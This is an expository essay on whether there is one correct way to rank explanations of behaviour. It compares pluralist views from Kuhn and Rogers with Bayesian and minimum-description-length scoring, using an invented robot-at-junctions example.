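# Is there one correct way to rank explanations of behaviour?

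## What it means to rank explanations of behaviour

An explanation of behaviour is a hypothesis that predicts what an agent does. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. The hypothesis can be a rule, an algorithm, or a goal together with a way of pursuing it. More than one hypothesis usually fits what an observer has seen, and the question is which is best. Philosophers of science call the general form of this problem theory choice. They mostly agree that a good theory fits the evidence, predicts a lot and is simple, but they disagree about which theory to prefer when one fits better and another is simpler.

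The problem also comes up in practice. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how artificial neural networks work on the inside. Two research teams studied the same algorithmic task, and each gave a seemingly valid explanation of the same network, but the mechanisms they proposed contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that without agreed criteria, researchers in this position either suspend judgement or fall back on personal preference.

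### A robot at forty junctions

A small imaginary case, with invented figures, can introduce the criteria. An observer watches a robot drive through a building and pass 40 junctions. At each junction, the robot can turn left or right, and a lamp is in view. The observer considers four explanations of the robot's turns.

| Explanation | Errors in 40 turns | Length in bits | Where it makes predictions |
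|---|---|---|---|
| A: a list of all 40 turns | 0 | 40 | The 40 observed junctions, no new ones |
| B: the robot turns towards the lamp | 4 | 10 | Any junction with a lamp in view |
| C: the robot always turns left | 10 | 3 | Any junction |
| D: the robot turns towards the lamp, except at every seventh junction | 5 | 12 | No wider than B |

*Accuracy* is how closely an explanation's predictions match the observed behaviour. The table measures it crudely, by counting wrong turns. If an explanation gives probabilities, we can instead measure accuracy by the probability it gave to the turns the robot took, which is how Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it. Both measures cover only turns the observer has already seen. A has no errors because the observer copied it from the robot's record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a separate term, *fruitfulness*, for the probability an explanation gives to data that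 nobody had when it was proposed, and the table has no column for this.

*Explanatory power* is how much an explanation predicts, which depends on how specific its predictions are and how many aspects of the behaviour and how many situations they cover. Saying that the robot will turn either left or right at every junction predicts nothing, because it is true whichever way the robot turns. In *From Probability to Consilience*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020) measure specificity, which they call precision, as the average log-probability that an explanation would give to the data if the explanation were true. Precision is therefore high when an explanation concentrates probability on a few outcomes. They don't always treat precision as a merit, because the world is sometimes unpredictable and a less precise explanation may then be better.

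All four explanations of the robot predict a single turn wherever they apply, so they are equally specific. None of them predicts anything besides its turns, such as its speed. They differ in power only because they differ in *scope*, the range of situations in which an explanation makes predictions. A makes no prediction at the forty-first junction. B makes one there if a lamp is in view, and C makes one whether or not a lamp is in view.

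Usage varies a good deal. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024), a survey of the terms in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, lists authors who use "explanatory power" more narrowly, to mean how much less surprising a theory makes an observation.

*Simplicity* is how little it takes to state an explanation, by some chosen measure. The table uses length in bits (binary digits). A needs one bit for each turn. B needs only 10 because the observer's language already has short expressions for "lamp" and "turn towards", and it would be longer in a language without them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and they warn that different measures may rank the same explanations differently.

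### What the criteria settle by themselves

D looks like an attempt to improve on B. The two differ at five junctions (the 7th, 14th, 21st, 28th and 35th). D corrects B's errors at two of these but introduces errors at the other three. It therefore has one more error than B and two more bits, with no extra scope.

One explanation *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. B dominates D, so we can choose between them without deciding whether accuracy matters more than simplicity. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats a closely related principle as a minimal standard of rationality: if a theory beats its rival on every criterion, it must rank higher overall. Because B and D tie on scope, preferring B requires a slightly stronger principle, that a tie on one criterion does not cancel a lead on the others, and it is hard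 to see how a defender of D could object to it.

No such argument ranks A, B and C against each other. A is the most accurate, C is the simplest and has the widest scope, and B is between them on all three criteria. They form the *frontier*, the set of explanations that no rival dominates. Being on the frontier is only a modest merit, because it depends on which rivals people have thought of. A new explanation with B's scope, three errors and nine bits would dominate B and remove it from the frontier.

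Dominance gives a *partial ranking*, which orders some pairs and leaves others unordered. It orders only one of the six pairs in the table. A *complete ranking* orders every pair, with ties allowed. Okasha defines this as a relation "at least as good as" that holds in at least one direction between any two theories, holds between each theory and itself, and is transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z).

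Leaving two explanations unordered is different from ranking them equal. If A and B are exactly tied, a version of A that is one bit shorter but otherwise the same should rank above B. If A and B are unordered, that shorter version may still be unordered relative to B.

Even a single criterion, such as Okasha's example of scope, can fail to rank every pair of explanations. If one theory has more scope than another only when it has all the other's consequences and some more, then two theories can't be ranked by scope when each has consequences the other lacks. The robot's observer would face this problem with a fifth explanation, that the robot follows painted lines. Some junctions have a line but no lamp, and others have a lamp but no line, so neither this explanation nor B has more scope in that sense.

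A *score* assigns each explanation a number. Any score yields a complete ranking, and it may carry more information than the ranking does, because the gaps between the numbers can mean something. A simple score for the robot, leaving scope aside, is

score = bits + *w* × errors,

where lower is better and *w* is the number of bits that one error is worth. With *w* = 1, C wins with 13, just ahead of B with 14. With *w* = 2, B wins with 18. With *w* = 10, A wins with 40 and C comes last with 103. In general C comes first when *w* is below about 1.17, B comes first from there up to 7.5, and above 7.5 the bare list is best. D never comes first at any weight. It can still beat an explanation on the frontier, as it does at *w* = 2, where D scores 22 and C scores 23. That B dominates D shows only that D is worse than B.

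Probability theory gives another way to combine criteria. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so a high value of one can offset a low value of the other.

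### Predicting, attributing a goal, finding the cause

So far, "the robot turns towards the lamp" has described only the robot's turns. Many people would also take it to mean that the robot is trying to reach the lamp. Distinguishing these two readings requires three terms from the study of decision-making.

A *policy* π is the rule that gives an agent's action in each situation. Researchers represent a goal with a *reward function* R, which gives a number for each situation and action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, connect the two with a *planner* p, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so that p(R) = π. In their account of a human agent, the planner "encodes all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human". For the robot, R might give 1 to any turn that brings it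 closer to the lamp and 0 to any other. A planner that always picked the higher number would produce B's predictions exactly. One that sometimes picked the lower number could also produce the four turns that B gets wrong.

With these terms one can separate three tasks that all go by the name of explaining what the robot does.

If the task is to predict what the robot will do, two explanations that yield the same policy are equally good, whatever else they claim, though one may be easier to state or use.

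Saying what the robot is trying to do requires a reward function and some view of the planner. The four turns away from the lamp might be mistakes by a robot that is after the lamp, or correct moves by a robot that is after something else. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) relates goals to behaviour through a principle of rationality, by which goals steer an agent towards actions likely to achieve them. Attributing a goal therefore also means assuming something about how well the agent pursues it. Goals can also be described more or less specifically. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese, and ask whether it wants that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Similarly, the robot may be after this lamp, or light, or warmth. If the lamp is the only source of light and heat in the building,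 all three goals fit the 40 turns equally well.

Another task of an explanation is to say what produces the behaviour. A robot with two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side, will steer towards a lamp without storing any information about where the lamp is. A robot with a map and the lamp's coordinates could make the same turns. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) illustrates the difference between prediction and mechanism with a barometer, whose reading helps forecast the weather without identifying the mechanism behind it. According to the paper, predicting successfully may be enough where people can check forecasts against outcomes. Predicting the effect of a new intervention requires knowing the mechanism. An engineer who knew the robots' wiring could predict that taping over one sensor would affect the first robot but not the second,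 while an explanation that only predicts their turns gives no reason to expect this.

The second and third tasks can overlap. Rajcic and Søgaard distinguish behavioural approaches, which attribute goals to an agent based on what it does, from mechanistic ones, which look for goals in its internal states. On the mechanistic approach, finding the goal is part of finding the cause. But a ranking that is right for one task may well be wrong for another, and some disputes about the best explanation are really about which task the explanation is meant for.

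### Three claims and four positions

A *canonical score* is a single measure of quality that every rational judge ought to use. People who say that there is no right way to rank explanations may have any of three claims in mind:

1. No canonical score exists.
2. Many acceptable scores exist.
3. No acceptable score exists.

In the robot's case, the second claim would mean that two observers can both be perfectly rational even if one sets *w* at 1 and prefers C while the other sets it at 2 and prefers B. The third would mean that neither is perfectly rational, because every way of combining the criteria breaks some requirement a rational judge cannot give up. The second and third claims contradict each other, but each implies the first, that no canonical score exists. The first claim alone leaves open whether more than one score is acceptable or none is.

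Okasha draws this distinction for algorithms that choose between scientific theories. He attributes "many" to the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, and he sees the threat of "none" in Arrow's theorem, a result about combining the preferences of individuals. He thinks the difference matters a great deal. If there are too many algorithms, one can look for further conditions to narrow them down, or accept that rational people may choose differently, but neither response helps if there are none. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*, a reply to Okasha, contrasts criteria that do not fully determine the choice with criteria that "cannot determine it at all". Even if there were no algorithm, B would still rank above D, because B dominates D and so ranking them doesn't require weighing one criterion against another.

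There are four positions on how to rank explanations. Pluralists judge explanations by several criteria and hold that there is no one correct way to combine these into a score. Others, including Wojtowicz and DeDeo, hold that one score is enough, either the posterior probability or the closely related *description length*, which is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis and then the data with its help. A third group holds that the ranking depends on what the explanation is for. They can cite the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who, as Zukerman reports, counted simplicity among the virtues that give reasons to prefer a theory regardless of whether it is true. The fourth group ranks explanations by whether they identify the true cause. For them, the best explanation of the robot's turns is the one that correctly describes what produces them, even if it is longer than B and no better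 at predicting the next turn.

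## The view that there are several criteria and no canonical score

The best-known argument for pluralism concerns scientific theories, and Kuhn set it out in his essay of 1977.

### Kuhn's argument from the history of science

Kuhn begins with five criteria that he thinks scientists share, though he doesn't claim that the list is complete. A theory should be accurate, and it should be consistent both with itself and with other accepted theories about related things. It should have broad scope, with consequences that go far beyond the observations that prompted it. It should be simple, by which he means that it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. It should also be fruitful, leading scientists to new phenomena or to unnoticed relationships between known ones.

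The robot's table had no column for consistency with other theories, but this criterion could easily matter. According to explanation B, the robot turns towards the lamp. If a technician reports that the robot has no light sensor, we have good reason to doubt B, even though it gets 36 of the 40 turns right.

Kuhn says that scientists who use these criteria face two difficulties. Each criterion is imprecise, so people can reasonably disagree about how it applies to a particular theory. The criteria also conflict, so a theory can do better than its rival on one and worse on another. His main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which put a stationary Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, which put the sun there.

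Accuracy gave no reason to prefer Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time, which explained how stones fall and how water pumps work, required a stationary central Earth. Simplicity favoured Copernicus, but only in one sense. Astronomers needed about as much labour to compute the positions of planets in either system. But to explain only the rough features of the motions, such as why planets sometimes appear to go backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Kuhn says this sense of simplicity mattered a great deal to Kepler and Galileo, although it wasn't the most natural one for professional astronomers.

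Sometimes a single criterion favours different theories in different areas. Chemists once had to choose between the oxygen theory of combustion and the older theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in reactions, while the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do. Each theory was more accurate in its own area, and Kuhn argues that chemists could disagree about which area mattered more without violating any criterion.

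Okasha thinks that the problem of imprecision reduces to the problem of conflict. If "simple" has two senses, we can replace it with two clear criteria, mathematical economy and ease of computation, and then ask how much weight to give each. This works for the astronomical case, where Kuhn has already identified the two senses, but it may not work in general. *Thomas Kuhn’s Theory of Rationality*, a reconstruction of Kuhn's position, emphasises that scientists learn what "simple" or "accurate" means from textbook examples, which stress the strengths of the winning theory and omit those of its rivals. When scientists later face a case with good reasons on both sides, they extend the examples in different ways, depending on their experience. Scientists who learned a criterion this way may have no complete list of senses to split it into.

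The article also gives a formula for how a scientist might weigh the criteria:

value of theory *t* = *m*₁*v*₁(*t*) + *m*₂*v*₂(*t*) + … + *m*ₙ*v*ₙ(*t*)

Each *v*(*t*) measures, from 0 to 1, how well the theory does on one criterion. Each *m* is the weight of that criterion, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. The ratio of two weights determines how much of one quality the scientist would give up to gain a given amount of another. On this reconstruction, a scientist chooses rationally by taking the theory with the highest weighted sum. Two scientists can weight the criteria differently or disagree about how well a theory meets a given criterion, so they can rationally choose different theories. The weighted sum is the article's simplification, and Kuhn's argument doesn't depend on it.

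### Rogers on explanations of behaviour

Morgan Rogers applies a similar view to behaviour in *Goal-directedness via explanations*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The series tries to say precisely what makes an agent goal-directed. Rogers's working idea is that an agent is goal-directed to the extent that a goal explains its behaviour better than other kinds of explanation. He compares explanations on three criteria: accuracy, explanatory power, and complexity. He writes that he does not expect there to be a "unique right or best way to compare explanations".

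Kuhn left his criteria informal, but Rogers tries to define his mathematically. This makes Rogers's posts a good test of pluralism, because exact definitions should remove the disagreements if they come only from loose wording. However, each definition requires the observer to make a further choice.

### Measuring accuracy

In the simplest case, each explanation predicts exactly one behaviour. Rogers represents this with a map *f* from explanations to behaviours, so that an explanation *e* predicts *f*(*e*). The accuracy of *e* depends on how far *f*(*e*) is from the observed behaviour, and the observer has to choose what "far" means. Rogers imagines two predictions of an agent's path, one of which is always a step late, while the other is right about half the time but occasionally wildly wrong.

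An invented example shows how the choice of distance measure affects the ranking. An agent moves one cell along a corridor at each of ten steps. One prediction runs a step late, so it is one cell out at every step. A second, erratic prediction is exactly right at five steps, one cell out at four, and 16 cells out at the remaining one. If we count the steps at which each prediction is right, the erratic one ranks higher, because the late one is never right. If we use the average distance from the agent's true position, the late one ranks higher, because it is out by one cell on average and the erratic one by two. Someone who only wants to know which rooms the agent will pass could ignore timing, and would find almost nothing wrong with the late prediction.

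An explanation may also allow more than one behaviour, as when many policies do equally well by the same reward function. Rogers then replaces the map with a relation that links each explanation to every behaviour it allows. The observer measures the distance from the observed behaviour to each of these, and combines the results by taking the smallest, the largest or a weighted average. For example, the empty claim that the robot turns either left or right at every junction allows every possible run of 40 turns. It has no errors by the smallest distance, which makes it as accurate as the complete list A. It has 40 errors by the largest distance and 20 by a plain average. So the observer can't measure accuracy without deciding how much to penalise vagueness, which is a question about explanatory power.

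Probabilities build such a penalty in. Rogers lets each explanation give a probability density over behaviours and defines

accuracy = ∫ *f*(*e*)(*x*) *b*(*x*) d*μ*(*x*).

Here *f*(*e*)(*x*) is the density that explanation *e* assigns to behaviour *x*, the function *b* represents what the observer saw, and the measure *μ* gives the size of each set of behaviours. The density must integrate to 1, so an explanation that allows many behaviours assigns little density to each. If there are finitely many behaviours and the observer knows which one occurred, the integral is the probability that the explanation assigns to that behaviour.

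Rogers says that it isn't obvious what *μ* should be. The observer also has to decide what counts as one behaviour. If it is a single turn, B has an average score of 0.90, and an explanation that treats every turn as a coin toss scores 0.50. If it is the whole run of 40 turns, B scores 0, because it predicted a run that did not occur, and the coin-toss explanation scores higher, at about one in a trillion. The observer can raise B's score for the whole run to about two in a million by changing B to predict that the robot turns towards the lamp with probability 0.9, but that is a new explanation, and it takes more bits to state.

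The integral can also rank a false explanation above the true one when an agent is partly unpredictable. Suppose an agent goes left 70% of the time, with no pattern to its choices. The explanation "always left" gives probability 1 to what happens on 70% of occasions and 0 to what happens on the rest, so its average score is 0.70. The forecast "left with probability 0.7, right with probability 0.3" is exactly correct, but its average score is only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

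A *logarithmic score* takes the average logarithm of the probability instead, and it reverses the order. With logarithms to base 2, the correct forecast scores about −0.88, where higher is better. "Always left" scores minus infinity, because it gave zero probability to right turns that occurred. The reversal doesn't depend on this infinity, since "left with probability 0.99" scores about −2.0 on the logarithmic measure, far below the correct forecast, and 0.696 on the linear one, well above it.

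The linear score suits someone who must guess each turn and wants to be right as often as possible. If an agent turns left 70% of the time, someone who always guesses "left" will be right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses "left" at random on 70% of occasions will be right 58% of the time. But the linear score rewards overconfidence, so it is a poor measure of how well an explanation describes the agent's tendencies. Once we know what we are trying to measure, we can therefore settle some choices between measures by argument, and a pluralist shouldn't treat all of them as matters of taste.

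Rogers discusses another kind of accuracy for cases such as a wasp that dies in a sugar trap. It judges a proposed goal by how much reward the observed behaviour would earn.

### Measuring how much an explanation predicts

An explanation can lack power because it predicts only some aspects of what happens. Rogers gives the example of a charged particle in a box with a vertical magnetic field. Newton's theory of gravity predicts the particle's vertical motion well but predicts little about its horizontal motion. One could try to measure an explanation's power by counting the independent quantities it predicts. Rogers finds that this count fails even for the particle, because a full description of its vertical motion gives a height at every moment and so already contains infinitely many quantities. He suggests that a local notion of dimension might avoid the problem, but does not work it out.

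Explanations also differ in scope. To measure this, Rogers lists the conditions *p* that could affect the behaviour and introduces a probability measure *η* for how often each set of conditions occurs. He then wants to average an explanation's accuracy over all conditions. However, the formula he gives is

*Q* = ∫∫ *f*(*e*(*p*))(*x*) d*μ*(*x*) d*η*(*p*),

and this leaves out the observed behaviour. The inner integral adds up the explanation's own density, which always totals 1, so *Q* equals 1 for every explanation, good or bad. The formula needs a factor *b*ₚ(*x*) for the behaviour observed under conditions *p*:

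*Q* = ∫∫ *f*(*e*(*p*))(*x*) *b*ₚ(*x*) d*μ*(*x*) d*η*(*p*).

Rogers describes *Q* in words as an integral of the accuracy measurement, so this is evidently what he meant.

The corrected formula still does not specify *η*. Suppose B is right at 90% of junctions with a lamp in view and makes no prediction elsewhere, while C ("always left") is right at 75% of all junctions. Let *s* be the share of junctions with a lamp in view. If making no prediction scores 0, B averages 0.9*s* and beats C only when *s* is above about 0.83. If the observer treats a missing prediction as a coin toss worth 0.5, B needs only *s* above 0.625. Rogers lets *η* stand for either the frequencies the observer has seen or those the observer expects. All 40 junctions so far had a lamp in view, so B scores higher on the observed frequencies. An observer who expects lamps at only half the junctions in the building would prefer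 C under either scoring rule.

Listing the relevant conditions in advance is hard. Rogers points out that scientists have often discovered an unknown variable only because an explanation failed somewhere unexpected. The observer also has to decide when two situations are the same. In the second post of the series, *Goal-directedness*, Rogers imagines a chess program that has stored a winning strategy for a certain position but keeps track of its two knights as separate pieces. If it reaches that position with the other knight on the board, it may not recognise the position and may even lose. An observer who treats the knights as interchangeable will see the program play the same position well on one day and badly on another, although these are two different positions in the program's model. Rogers responds with what he calls "relativism", the view that observers can base their judgements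 on many different models of the world and that their judgements will depend on the model they choose.

### Choosing the weights

Suppose that the observer has settled all of this and accepts the figures in the robot's table. The criteria still need weights. The earlier score counted bits and put a price on errors, and A, B or C came first depending on that price. Putting the price on bits instead gives the same rankings:

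score = errors + *v* × bits,

where *v*, the number of errors that one bit is worth, equals 1/*w*. A wins when *v* is below about 0.133, B from there to about 0.857, and C above that. D still never wins.

The table doesn't determine what *v* should be, or whether the score should be a sum. Suppose there were another explanation, a timetable with the same scope as B, which takes 30 bits to state and gets two turns wrong. No explanation in the table dominates it, because A is longer and the others make more errors. Yet it never wins under the formula above, because A beats it when *v* is below 0.2 and B beats it when *v* is above 0.1. An observer who thinks that errors become more serious as they accumulate might square them before adding the bits. With *v* = 0.5, the timetable then scores 19, against 20 for A and 21 for B, and comes first. So two observers could agree on *v* and still rank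 the explanations differently because they combine the criteria in different ways.

A person's judgements may not even follow a formula. Baumann (2005), in *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of ‘Is a Better Theory Than’*, argues that with two or more independent criteria, at least one of them nonlinear in a certain sense, "better than" can fail to be transitive. A judge could prefer Y to X and Z to Y, and still prefer X to Z. No score can represent such preferences, because Z's score would have to be both higher and lower than X's. Arrow's theorem is a more general threat to combining criteria.

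Some rankings can be ruled out even without a canonical score, and Okasha stresses that Kuhn never thought otherwise. Every formula that counts both errors and bits against an explanation ranks B above D, including the one with squared errors. *Thomas Kuhn’s Theory of Rationality* treats this as part of the minimum that rationality requires. A scientist who prefers a theory that is worse in one respect and no better in any other acts against the standards of her own activity, which Kuhn called the "surest index of irrationality". Observers can also disagree a good deal about weights and still make the same choice. One who sets *v* at 0.2 and another who sets it at 0.8 both choose B, though the second weights each bit four times as heavily.

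But this minimum is quite weak. It requires only that each weight be positive, so an observer could set *v* at 100. That observer would rank a one-bit rule that gets 30 of the 40 turns wrong above C, by 130 to 310. Most people would call this unreasonable, and a pluralist needs some way to agree with them. Kuhn could presumably reply that scientists with a shared training rarely have such extreme weights. That explains why such observers are rare, but not what is wrong with their judgement. A better version of pluralism would hold that there is a range of reasonable weights, with vague edges, and that no weight within it is uniquely correct.

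Rogers leaves the weights open. He proposes plotting each explanation by its complexity and by its combined accuracy and power, and looking at the frontier. He adds that a partial ordering might be enough for some purposes. Measuring complexity is a further problem, since he shows that the shorter of two explanations in one language can be the longer in another.

### Criteria that the list leaves out

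A reader of the first post objected that, by Rogers's criteria, the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles and the forces between them, would be an excellent explanation of almost anything an agent does. The theory is short compared with everything it covers, which in principle includes the behaviour of any robot or animal. Rogers accepted the point but said that it ignores the impossibility of computing the predictions. He thought the amount of computation needed to make a prediction falls somewhere between complexity and explanatory power, which blurs a line he had drawn between them.

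Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems were about equally easy for astronomers to calculate positions with. Rogers expects that he can mostly ignore how easy it is to get predictions from an explanation, because he plans to compare goals with algorithms and thinks the difference in difficulty between them will be roughly uniform. That seems optimistic. "It is trying to win" is a very short explanation of a chess program's play, but working out which move it predicts can take an enormous search. A list of simple rules for moving the pieces is longer but gives its predictions at once. This difference in difficulty grows as the game gets harder.

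Causality is another possible addition. After discussions at a conference, Rogers noted that we often prefer an explanation that identifies the causes of a behaviour to one that only describes it compactly. His example is Brownian motion, the random jittering of small particles in a fluid. We can describe it as a random walk, but Einstein explained it by molecules hitting the particles. Rogers was unsure whether causality is a separate criterion or a part of explanatory power that he could not yet measure. His existing criteria give causality no weight. In a comment on the post, he says that a simple algorithm with the right effects would explain a robot's behaviour better than the more complicated one it actually runs.

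Rogers leaves out elegance, humour and narrative structure, on the grounds that they appeal to us for psychological reasons. This helps keep the list of criteria short, but someone has to decide which qualities are rational merits. An observer who adds causality to the list may rank the robot's explanations differently from one who doesn't, even if they agree about everything else.

### Unknown weights, or no correct weights?

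All of this could be true even if there is one correct formula that nobody has found. *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* describes an objectivist tradition in philosophy that holds that such a formula exists, and quotes John Worrall's claim that there is "always an objective ordering of the available theories". On this view, each scientist's judgement is the correct one plus an error from personal history, and the judgements should converge as evidence accumulates.

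John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to Kuhn's side calling accuracy and simplicity "values". When two people disagree about values, it may be that neither is wrong, whereas at least one must be wrong when they disagree about a fact. Calling these criteria values therefore suggests that scientists choose them freely, and Norton thinks that using the word prejudges whether they do.

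The article on Kuhn's theory of rationality collects several of his replies. One is that philosophers have repeatedly failed to find the formula. This is some evidence, but people have failed for centuries to solve problems that turned out to have solutions. Another is that agreement on a theory doesn't show that scientists are converging on a formula, because they may accept the same theory for different reasons. That removes an argument for objectivism but doesn't refute it. Kuhn also argues that disagreement is useful, because if scientists differ, the community explores several theories at once and is less likely to fail completely. But this doesn't show that each person's ranking is equally correct, since a community could get the same benefit by agreeing on which theory is best and still assigning some people to work on the others.

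A more promising reply is to ask what would make a weight correct. In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey defends the objectivity of scientific method by treating its norms as reliable means of reaching the truth. But he concedes that scientists must judge which norms are relevant in a given case and how much each one matters. So even if the criteria are objective, the weights may not be.

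For the robot, the answer depends on why the observer cares about simplicity. If the only reason is that simple rules tend to predict new turns better, the observer can send the robot through another 40 junctions, see which value of *v* would have picked the rule with the fewest new errors, and repeat this with other robots. There is then a fact about which weight works best, at least for robots of that kind, and the pluralist should admit that the observer just didn't know it. But an observer may also want a short rule because a colleague has to remember it, or may want to know whether to accept a few extra errors in exchange for a rule that covers the whole building. The observer could not learn how much these benefits are worth from more data about the robot's turns.

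## The view that one score suffices: probability and code length

People who think one score is enough consider only how well the evidence supports a rule. An observer may also want a short rule so that a colleague can remember it, but that doesn't affect how well the evidence supports it. They argue that the observer therefore doesn't need to choose how much weight to give errors relative to length, because probability theory determines it.

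In symbols, Bayes' rule for a hypothesis *H* and data *D* is

P(*H* | *D*) ∝ P(*H*) × P(*D* | *H*).

Taking logarithms to base 2 and changing the sign turns this product into a sum, in which lower is better:

−log₂ P(*H*) − log₂ P(*D* | *H*).

Both terms are numbers of bits. An efficient code gives shorter strings to more probable messages, so a message with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. The first term is therefore the length of the hypothesis in a code that matches the prior, and the second is the length of the data in a code that matches the hypothesis. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes them as *L*(*H*) and *L*(*D* | *H*). The hypothesis with the smallest total also has the highest posterior.

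Jorma Rissanen proposed ranking hypotheses by this total in 1978, a proposal that became known as the minimum description length principle, or MDL. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the principle broadly says that the shortest description of some data provides the best explanation of them. Rissanen treated hypotheses as languages for describing regularities. He thought we usually have no grounds for assuming that any of our hypotheses generated the data, and he did not think that the shortest description is probably true. So a Bayesian and a follower of Rissanen can agree on the whole ranking and still disagree about whether the top hypothesis is likely to be true.

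### The robot's turns in bits

The earlier score for the robot priced each error at *w* bits and left *w* open. Code length gives a price. To reconstruct the robot's 40 turns from B ("the robot turns towards the lamp"), a reader needs B itself and a note of which four turns B gets wrong. There are 91,390 ways to choose 4 turns out of 40, a number that mathematicians call "40 choose 4", so the note takes log₂ 91,390 ≈ 16.5 bits. The same calculation for the other explanations gives these totals:

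| Explanation | Length in bits | Errors | Bits to say which turns were errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the list of turns | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| B: towards the lamp | 10 | 4 | 16.5 | 26.5 |
| C: always left | 3 | 10 | 29.7 | 32.7 |
| D: towards the lamp, except at every seventh junction | 12 | 5 | 19.3 | 31.3 |

B ranks first. The reader also has to know the number of errors, but stating a number from 0 to 40 takes about 5.4 bits whichever explanation we use, so this doesn't affect the ranking.

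We can make the same comparison with probabilities. C is 7 bits shorter than B, so its prior is 2⁷ = 128 times as high. The data are about 9,275 times as probable under B as under C, which is the ratio of "40 choose 10" to "40 choose 4". B therefore ends up about 72 times as probable as C. To calculate these likelihoods, we treat every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable beforehand. The robot's actual run then has a probability of 1/(41 × 91,390) under B, which is equivalent to 5.4 + 16.5 bits.

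The code also determines how errors add up. The first error in 40 turns adds 5.3 bits, while the tenth adds only 1.6. Squaring the errors is therefore wrong by this standard, because it makes each additional error count more rather than less. The 30-bit timetable with two errors, which ranked first when we squared the errors, now totals 39.6 bits and beats only the list.

A one-bit rule that gets 30 of the 40 turns wrong comes second, which looks odd. Its total is 30.7 because naming the ten turns it gets right takes as many bits as naming ten errors. In effect, the code uses the opposite rule. We can prevent this by allowing only error rates below one half, so that anyone who wants to use the opposite rule has to state it. But then the observer has to make some assumption about errors before calculating the code length.

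### How flexible hypotheses lose ground

Bayes' rule penalises flexible hypotheses even without a separate penalty for length. Suppose a version of B has one error rate for the first 20 junctions and another for the last 20. If we choose the two rates after seeing the record, this version can fit any record at least as well as B does, because the rates are allowed to be equal. But if every pair of rates is equally probable beforehand, and two of the four errors fell in each half, the flexible version gives the observed run a probability of about 1 in 15.9 million, while B gives it about 1 in 3.7 million.

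The flexible version does worse because it assigns some of its probability to records in which the halves differ a lot, and the robot's record isn't one of them. If all four errors had come in the second half, the flexible version would have been ahead by a factor of about 1.75.

Grünwald describes a case from the psychology of perception, where two formulas relate the physical intensity of a stimulus, such as a light, to how strong it seems. Stevens' formula is *y* = *ax*ᵇ and Fechner's is *y* = *a* ln(*x* + *b*), each with random noise added. Both have two adjustable parameters, so counting parameters gives no reason to prefer either. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens' formula fitted better in 67% of the trials, although all the data came from Fechner's. Stevens' formula can fit more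 patterns, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

A later version of MDL, which Grünwald calls refined MDL, measures this flexibility directly. It assigns a whole family of hypotheses the length

(bits for the data under the best-fitting member) + (parametric complexity of the family),

where the parametric complexity is, roughly, the logarithm of the number of members that data could tell apart. For the family of all possible lists of 40 turns, it is exactly 40 bits, since there are 2⁴⁰ lists and each predicts a different run. So A's length is more than an accident of how the observer wrote it down. It is the cost of picking one list out of 2⁴⁰ after seeing the answer.

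In the original two-part code, we name one hypothesis and then use it to encode the data. A Bayesian code instead uses a weighted average of all the hypotheses. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) reports Grünwald's result that for any two-part code there is a Bayesian code that is never longer and often shorter. A shorter code is better for compression or prediction, but the Bayesian code doesn't name a single explanation. According to the paper, when the task is to select one, both approaches in its setting choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

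### Explanatory virtues as parts of Bayes' rule

A pluralist may object that explanations have more virtues than fit and brevity. Wojtowicz and DeDeo reply that the familiar virtues are parts of a single Bayesian calculation. They write the logarithm of the posterior of an explanation *E*, given facts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, as a sum of four parts (plus a constant that is the same for every explanation):

log *p*(*E* | *x*) = Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *E*) + log [*p*(*x* | *E*) / Π *p*(*x*ᵢ | *E*)] + Σ log *T*ᵢ(*E*) + log π(*E*).

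The first part is *descriptiveness*, which measures how well the explanation predicts each fact alone. The second is *co-explanation*, which measures how much better it predicts the facts together than one by one. Suppose the robot turns left at half the junctions and slows down at half of them, and these are always the same junctions. An explanation that treats turning and slowing as two independent coin tosses gives what happens at each junction a probability of 1/4, which is a code length of 2 bits. An explanation that says the robot slows down exactly when it turns left gives it a probability of 1/2, which is a code length of 1 bit. The two explanations are equally descriptive, since each gives any single fact a probability of 1/2, but the second has 1 bit more co-explanation per junction.

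The terms *T*ᵢ are *theoretical values*, which a judge can assess before seeing any data. They include simplicity, *power* and *unification*. Power is how much descriptiveness the judge would expect an explanation to have if it were true, and unification is how much co-explanation. The last term, π(*E*), represents background knowledge about the case.

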